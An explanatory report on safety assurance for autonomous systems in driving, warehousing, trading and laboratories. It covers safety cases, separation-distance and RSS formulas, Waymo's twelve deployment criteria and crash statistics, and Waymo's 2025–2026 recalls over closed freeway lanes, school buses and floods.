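# Safety assurance for autonomous agents in driving, warehousing, trading and laboratory automation

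## Bounded agents and what a safety case must show

Safety assurance means giving good reasons to believe that a system will cause serious harm very rarely, if at all. Engineers have long practised it on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Driverless cars, warehouse robots, trading programs and self-driving laboratories now need it too. Unlike most older machines, they choose their own actions. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice.

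All of these are domain-specific agents, which choose their own actions within a fixed kind of task and have only the tools that task needs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its example is an airline's customer-support agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot go on the internet. A general-purpose agent takes on open-ended tasks with broadly usable tools such as a browser or a command line. The paper names Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands, as an example.

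When an agent has only a short list of tools, engineers can write down what must not happen. A warehouse robot can drive, turn, lift and lower, and engineers can check how each action could hurt a person. Nobody can do that for everything a command line makes possible. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point, that traditional methods rely on clear system boundaries and known failure modes, which general-purpose systems lack. Safety arguments for these systems therefore tend to start from something else, such as what the underlying model is unable to do.

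A bounded task can still have a messy setting. A driverless car does little more than steer, accelerate and brake, but the streets it drives on vary with no obvious limit. The setting also changes the danger. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) consider the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it needs a limit on how much force it uses when touching frail residents. In the factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

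### Objectives, constraints and evaluation criteria

An objective is the quantity or goal that engineers build the system to pursue. A constraint is a limit on the system's actions that applies regardless of the objective. An evaluation criterion is a stated test, with a pass mark, used to decide whether people may deploy the system or accept its result. The examples here are invented but typical of their sectors.

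| Sector | Objective | Constraint | Evaluation criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Reach the passenger's destination quickly | Never enter a junction on a red light | Fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers on the same roads |
| Warehousing | Move as many bins per hour as possible | Cut drive power when a person is too close | Stop short of a test object in every trial at full load |
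| Trading | Buy 100,000 shares at close to the day's average price | Block any single order above a set size | Stay within a loss limit when replaying past trading days |
| Laboratory | Find the recipe with the highest yield | Never heat the vessel above a set temperature | Obtain the same yield, within a stated margin, in a repeat run |

Unlike an objective, a constraint cannot be traded for gains elsewhere. Suppose a robot's planning software adds points for speed and subtracts points for passing near people. If enough bins are waiting, the points for speed can outweigh the penalty, and the robot will pass near someone. Engineers therefore usually enforce a true constraint with something other than the planner. In a warehouse, this is a safety function, a separately engineered and tested mechanism that overrides the planning software, such as a scanner that cuts drive power. In trading,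 it is a pre-trade control, an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this separation keeps the parts that need the strongest assurance small and simple.

Evaluation criteria are separate from the running system, and each criterion detects only what it measures. A trading program can be tested on ten years of past prices without a large loss and still do badly on a day unlike any in that period.

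### A safety case for one hazard

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a robot driving towards a person. Engineers have several methods for finding hazards and their causes before an accident happens. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they consider what might happen if each output of a system came late, wrong or not at all. In fault tree analysis, they start from a known hazard and work down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, examines how components, operators and organisations control one another, because these interactions can cause harm even when every part works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that these methods are not an exact science and that much depends on the skill of the people using them.

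The results are used in a safety case, which is usually defined as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific operating environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition from a British defence standard. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The idea was that a regulator should set the goals and the operator, who knows the plant, should show how the plant meets them.

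Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a common way to lay out a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a document or result that supports a claim, such as a reliability report. The argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the larger claim. Waymo's safety case for its driverless taxis is much too large to fit on a page, so it is easier to start with the single hazard of a wheeled warehouse robot meeting a person in an aisle.

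The top claim is that the robot will not strike a person in the aisles of this warehouse while it is moving. To argue for it, an engineer needs to know how far away the robot must detect someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the formula from the standard for placing protective sensors around machines:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the line where the sensor detects a person and the dangerous part of the machine. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for someone walking. T is the time from detection until the machine stops, and C is an allowance for how far part of a body can intrude before the sensor detects it.

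The formula assumes that the machine is stationary. If the machine is moving, its speed must be added to the person's. For example, a robot might travel at 1.5 metres per second and need one second to stop (invented but plausible figures). The robot and the person then approach each other at 3.1 metres per second, so the robot must detect the person from at least 3.1 metres plus C away. This slightly overestimates the distance needed, because the robot slows down as it brakes, but a safety calculation should err in that direction. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025) derives its separation requirement from the same worst case, in which the vehicle and the person head towards each other at full speed.

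The top claim now splits into two. The detection claim is that the scanner detects any person in the robot's path at the required distance or further. The stopping claim is that the robot stops within one second of the scanner's signal. The argument is that if both claims hold and nobody runs, the robot cannot reach a person while it is still moving.

The main evidence for the detection claim comes from trials in which engineers drive the robot at objects that stand in for a person. NIST, the American standards institute, describes two cylinders that older American and European standards prescribe for testing a vehicle's bumper. One is 200 millimetres across and 600 long, roughly the size of a fallen body, and lies in the path. The other is 70 millimetres across and 400 tall, roughly the size of a lower leg, and stands upright. The engineers also need evidence that the scanner and its wiring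 seldom fail. The industry grades reliability in performance levels, and TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, explains that the standard for driverless trucks sets a level for each safety function according to the hazards involved. All of this evidence depends on the assumption that a real person will appear to the scanner much as the test cylinder does, in plain view and from the required distance.

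The evidence for the stopping claim is the longest stopping time recorded in braking trials at top speed with the heaviest permitted load. The claim assumes that the working floor resembles the floor in the trials, so a puddle of oil is enough to invalidate it. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international standard for these vehicles, defines a floor as a level, smooth, prepared surface.

Writing the assumptions down helps reviewers find where the safety case could fail. A worker on a ladder may have no leg at the height of the scanner's beam. A worker who steps out from behind a rack may first be visible one metre away. Engineers can respond by narrowing their claim. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* does this with a requirement that the vehicle slow down in narrow passages such as doorways. On the invented figures, a robot that passes the ends of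 racks at 0.5 metres per second and stops in half a second needs about one metre of warning, plus C.

The warehouse cannot rely on test runs alone to show that the robot is safe from rare harms, because the runs would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system has run for some number of hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another equally long run without failure is only about even. Airliners have to keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. If engineers have studied a system's design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, a test run without failures supports a prediction of failure-free operation for roughly ten times as long. They set out the grounds for that confidence in the safety case.

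Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan also highlighted the danger that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

### The operating domain, and two sources of harm

The assumptions of the warehouse case together describe a place with level dry floors, loads up to a limit, and people on foot. In driving, such a description is called the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, for which the builders designed the system. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely inside those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches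 a safe state. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the ODD, the remedy is to narrow the ODD.

Warehouse operators, unlike road users, can rebuild the domain around the machine. ISO's truck standard, which does not cover public roads, distinguishes a confined zone, enclosed to keep people out, from a restricted zone, enclosed to keep out unauthorised people.

Harm inside the domain can come from a malfunction, such as a stuck brake, a dead sensor or a crashed program. Functional safety deals with these malfunctions, typically by using spare components and very reliable ones. Harm can also occur when nothing has broken. ISO (2022), in its standard 21448 for road vehicles, calls protection against this the safety of the intended functionality, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits in what the technology can do. One of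 its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, which could cause a rear-end collision even though every component is working.

The worker on the ladder shows why engineers distinguish breakdowns from hazards that arise when a system works as intended. A second scanner guards against the first one burning out, but if it is mounted at the same height, its beam also passes below the worker. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time. They add that safety engineering traditionally concentrated on breakdowns and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption is hard to justify for autonomous systems.

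The same difficulty arises between components as well as within them. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failure" for harm caused by unanticipated interactions between parts that each meet their own requirements. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Trading programs are particularly exposed to such failures because each responds in large part to what other programs do.

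### When stopping is not safe

A safe state is a condition the system can enter in which engineers expect it to do no further harm. The fallback is the action the system takes to try to reach that state after a fault or a crash. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a train fails and comes to a halt, so passengers arrive late but nobody is hurt.

Wheeled warehouse robots come close to that ideal. The harm to avoid is mostly striking or crushing a person, and a wheeled robot without drive power on a level floor does neither. A walking robot, however, needs its motors to stay upright, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that its stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The paper therefore presents its separation distance only as a bound from worst-case measurements, not as a certified value.

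In trading, the harm is financial losses for the firm and distorted prices for everyone else in the market. The safe state is a halted order flow, in which the program sends no new orders and cancels those still waiting. But the firm still holds its existing positions, and their value keeps changing during the halt. Halting between two trades meant to offset each other can leave the firm more exposed than making both or neither.

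Laboratory hazards include burns, toxic releases, explosions, wrecked equipment and wrong results that other chemists then rely on. The safe state for a running experiment is a quenched reaction, which a person or machine has stopped by cooling it or adding a substance that uses up the reactive ingredients. Cutting the power stops the coolant pump but not the reaction. Thermal runaway, in which a reaction heats itself faster than it loses heat, is among the failures that McDermid and colleagues list from the early days of safety engineering.

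In driving, the harm is injury and death, and the obvious safe state is a stationary car. ISO's standard uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle enters to reduce risk when it cannot complete a trip. People disagree about whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane qualifies. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes separating the condition a car can attain from the one people should expect of it. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the best attainable condition and the one people should expect. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the car can manage, but its wheels and engine still work and the shoulder is within reach. The essay would count that stop as a failure of the driving system, though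 perhaps a forgivable one.

The definition affects how companies may describe their cars. The industry's scale separates level 3 automation, where a person must be ready to take over, from level 4, where the system must reach the minimal risk condition unaided. If that condition means whatever the system can achieve at the time, a car that can do no better than stop in its own lane always achieves it and so qualifies as level 4.

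## How Waymo decides that a driverless car is safe to deploy

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis without drivers in more than ten American cities. Its cars are level 4, so nobody on board has the job of taking over when something goes wrong. Before the company makes a major change to the software or opens a new city, it has to satisfy itself that the cars will be safe enough. It has published its method in unusual detail, along with crash data that outsiders can use to judge the results.

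Waymo's standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from the international standards for road vehicles. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), written for the company, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. The definition allows some risk to remain but does not specify how much. Engineering alone cannot determine the amount, because it depends on what the public will tolerate. A developer has to turn the phrase into specific criteria, each with a measurable target.

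Favarò and colleagues sort sources of harm into three layers. Architectural hazards lie in the vehicle itself, such as a blind spot caused by the placement of its sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards are the rest. They arise because a taxi fleet operates among passengers, depots and strangers, and they include a malicious person getting into the car.

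The layers overlap, and a hazard in one can have its remedy in another. If a parked van hides part of the pavement, Waymo could move a sensor to a better position, which is an architectural remedy, or make the car slow down, which is a behavioural one. Within the behavioural layer, Waymo also checks that its tests include conflicts started by its own car and by other road users, and cars with a failed part as well as those in full working order. Waymo can use some measures to judge a single event, while others, such as a crash rate, only describe an average.

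### Why counting miles takes too long

Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about testing airliners also applies to a company that tries to prove its cars are safe just by driving them, though the numbers are smaller. If deaths happen at random at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance that a fleet drives n miles without one is e^(−r × n), which falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3. So after n miles without a death, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

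In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet must drive to show that its death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence, the distance is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

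Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That appears very close to the mileage needed to show that they are safe, but the miles come from many software releases, and a new release could drive worse than earlier ones. The miles also come from five urban areas, while the national rate includes country roads and freeways. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and says it has not yet driven enough in its areas to detect a difference in fatal crashes alone.

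To get around the shortage of data on deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulator and come from the company's own research, but they provide some evidence about deaths without waiting for more to occur.

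### The twelve criteria

Waymo therefore has to predict how a release will perform. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company uses to review each candidate for deployment, which is a specific combination of software, hardware and vehicle for a specific service.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Hazard layer | Evidence |
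|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether analysts have traced the causes of hazards and reduced those above a risk target | All three | Completed analysis |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Architectural | Risk assessment |
| Verification and validation | Which written requirements have passed their tests, and how risky the remaining ones are | All three | Test results |
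| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car escapes conflicts that other road users start | Behavioural | Prediction |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark | Behavioural | Prediction |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need retrieving | Behavioural | Prediction |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic rules | Behavioural | Prediction |
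| Vulnerable road users | Conduct near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behavioural | Prediction |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury | Behavioural | Prediction |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each reported bug, rated by its worst plausible harm | Architectural and behavioural | Completed reviews |
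| Risk management | Which known risks remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time | All three | Issue tracking |
| Field safety | New hazards in the working fleet | All three | Monitoring after launch |

Waymo tests collision avoidance by comparing its software with a model driver in the same scenario. One such model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents someone who is sober, alert and looking the right way, which is a higher standard than average human driving. However, Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so good results elsewhere in a group can make up for a collision that the model driver would have avoided.

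Engineers predict a new release's collision rate from real collisions and near misses in testing and earlier service, and from simulations of how these encounters could have gone differently. They then compare the predicted rate with a human benchmark and check whether the release does worse than previous ones.

The impeded progress criterion covers cars that stop where they should not. Waymo sets target rates for these stops and separately considers those that happen near high-speed routes, those that delay other vehicles, and those that require staff to recover the car from the street. It also estimates how much the stops add to the collision rate. A release that avoided crashes by stopping whenever a situation was uncertain could therefore still fail.

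The high severity criterion has to cover dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. Waymo cannot count these, but it can track how quickly its engineers discover new kinds. If they keep finding more, their list is probably far from complete.

Several of the other criteria assess the company's own work. An engineer who finds a bug has to consider the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it caused none in the test. If a risk is still above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it, it goes on a list with deadlines, and managers have to approve how it is handled.

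Field safety is the main criterion Waymo applies after launch. Staff watch the working fleet for new hazards and can suspend all or part of the service. *Safe to Deploy* explains that Waymo also uses crash data to check its predictions. If cars crash more often than predicted, both the release and the prediction method may be at fault. But neither the 2025 paper nor Waymo's public data page gives the predicted rates, so outsiders can't compare the reported crashes with Waymo's predictions.

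### Turning a rule of the road into a formula

To test whether a car obeys traffic rules, engineers first have to make the rules precise. For example, a program needs a number for the distance in "keep a safe distance". The 2025 paper does not give Waymo's requirements, but Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, has published a model of its own that shows how a driving constraint can become a formula. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua introduced the model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017.

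For two cars in the same lane, RSS considers a bad but plausible case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, but less sharply than the car in front. The smallest safe gap, d, is:

d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − w² / (2 × B)

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed and t is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

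Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and could accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

- Before braking, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- While braking, it covers 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres.
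- The front car covers 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops.

The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is roughly two seconds of driving.

The gap is a constraint, so the car must keep it even when its passenger is late. If the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the car to brake. The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions about braking. If engineers assume that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the gap falls to about 13 metres. A company might be tempted to assume this because other drivers often cut into a 40-metre gap in busy traffic. The formula also fails if the front car hits a wall and stops faster than braking alone would allow. Keeping the gap also doesn't prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind.

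### Who makes the decision

Each of Waymo's criteria has a specialist owner who runs the tests, recommends a target and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision.

The board can approve a release with conditions. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, introduce the release to the fleet gradually, or cap the total miles. A cap limits the expected harm even if the predicted crash rate is wrong. The board can also divide the miles between cities so that the cars drive less where Waymo is less sure of them.

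According to Favarò and colleagues, the board judges the twelve results qualitatively. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. They argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. That seems fair, since there is no obvious way to weigh a cybersecurity weakness against a rise in minor collisions, but this approach leaves a lot to the board's discretion.

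A bigger problem for outsiders is that the paper describes Waymo's tests but not the targets for passing them, so they cannot tell whether the targets are strict or lenient. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values.

The people who propose the targets, judge the results and approve the release all work for Waymo, which wants to expand. Waymo has some protections against this conflict of interest, though they also rely on its own employees. It fixes or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation begins, so managers cannot easily lower them after seeing a poor result. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the teams that run the tests, and another reviewer checks that team's work for bias.

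### What TÜV SÜD audited

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes in 2025. Waymo says the work took several months.

For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed the policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed employees to see whether they followed those policies. The auditors concluded that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety arguments, and the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

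Remote assistance lets a car ask a human agent for information when it encounters a confusing situation. The agent does not steer, and Waymo says the car remains in control and need not rely solely on the agent's answer. The auditors examined training and working practices, partly during a visit of several days, and found that these practices followed another AVSC guideline.

Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that TÜV SÜD tested the cars' driving, reran the simulations or judged whether the targets were strict enough. The interviews can help reveal whether staff do what the safety case documents require. But even a company that follows a sound procedure could set a target too low or overlook a hazard. The audit gives people more reason to trust Waymo's process, but they still need the cars' record on the road to judge the cars themselves.

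### The crash record so far

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers the 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts, so the intervals here are calculated from the counts with a standard Poisson method that treats the human rate as exact.

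| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human rate | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The figure for serious injuries is the most impressive but also the least certain. Waymo marks the outcome of a potentially serious crash as unknown until it obtains the police report. Only three cases are confirmed, so three more from late reports would lower the reduction to about 90 per cent. In March, Waymo (2026) reported a 92 per cent reduction over 170 million miles, and in June Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent over 220 million. With so few cases, the rise to 95 per cent could easily be chance.

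The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense parts of a city. The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because otherwise a collision between two human drivers would count once while both drivers' miles were included, making human drivers look safer than they are.

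Another adjustment accounts for crashes that people never report. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, while federal researchers estimate that about 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate to include them. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

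Most of the benefit comes from certain kinds of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines the mix of crash types among several driverless fleets without using mileage, so it cannot show whether crash rates fell. But if one type of crash falls proportionally more than crashes overall, its share shrinks, and the paper's results are consistent with the reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo's researchers reported earlier over 56.7 million miles.

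The most useful check on the overall figures is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

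To get comparable numbers, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged which ones people would have reported. They kept only 22 per cent, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars in driverless operation. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Some of these judgements could be wrong. But Waymo would have had about 203 crashes at the human rate, so the researchers would need to have wrongly discarded about 140 Waymo crashes to account for the difference.

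The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human crashes depends mostly on the smaller group, and the gap between Waymo's 64 crashes and the 203 expected is far too large to be due to chance. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* is therefore wrong to object that a few dozen crashes are too few to compare with more than 24 million human ones.

The differences between cities are a better reason for caution. IIHS found reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes fell most in San Francisco, by 90 per cent. The two studies count different crashes over different years, so they do not necessarily conflict, but the size of the benefit depends on how researchers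 set up the comparison.

Some critics think the human benchmark is too easy. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. That is reasonable for judging whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent injuries, but it doesn't tell careful drivers whether riding in a Waymo would be safer than driving themselves.

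The cars also drive in favourable conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In the IIHS study, half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds tend to make crashes less severe. The driverless cars did not operate on freeways during the study, and freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

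The newspaper also notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much.

In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal", although it acknowledges on its methodology page that no perfect comparison with human drivers exists. IIHS president David Harkey said more cautiously, in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute also wants better national data. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes both, but most of its competitors do not, so researchers cannot calculate comparable crash rates for them.

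Waymo does not treat the crash record as proof that its next release is safe enough. The record pools many releases and mainly describes software that the company has since replaced. The crash rates also exclude freeway driving and any dangerous conduct that does not cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Problems around school buses and on freeways led to recalls and a freeway ban for Waymo in 2025 and 2026.

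## Waymo at closed freeway lanes, school buses and floods, 2025–2026

Waymo's driverless taxis began using freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. A year later, the company had withdrawn them from every freeway in the country. In the meantime, its cars also drove past stopped school buses and into floodwater.

Waymo filed five recalls over these problems. In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, that a product has a safety defect and that the company will fix it. The vehicles don't have to come off the road. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can send most fixes as software updates. Manufacturers write the recall reports, so most of the counts and causes below come from Waymo.

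| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still showing its stop signals | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
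| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after police had signalled them to stop | Software update |

### The freeway incursions

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo described these closures as pre-planned in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them.

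On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the Bay Area. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the software may have recognised the zone and still treated driving into it as the lesser danger.

Elliot Slade was riding through a construction zone with his fiancée that month when he saw police lights in the distance and felt the car speed up. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

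The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. A month later, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning.

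The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites Waymo's November recall report for at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. In one, three cars entered an active closure on US-101 near Burlingame. In another incident that autumn, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing or holding traffic to keep the road ahead clear, a maneuver called a traffic break. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* dates the two events to 5 and 6 November.

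On 6 November, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins calls it a software update, though the wording suggests that Waymo tightened limits on where or when the cars could use freeways, rather than improving how they recognise cones. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, and noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the order covers Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits. The order still allows the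 taxis on ordinary streets, unlike the DMV's 2023 suspension of Waymo's rival Cruise.

Waymo replied that the encounters on US-101 had caused no injuries or collisions. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, the company also stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere else, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

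Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and called them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the freeway fix when it announced the recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

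### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals stop. In the incidents behind the December 2025 recall, Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too soon.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two features of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This caused no known problems around school buses until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the path. This resembles the system failures Bloomfield and Rushby describe, since each feature seemed sound on its own.

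Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October. Waymo sent a fix to every affected car between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation", which the recall report mentions but does not describe. The report lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

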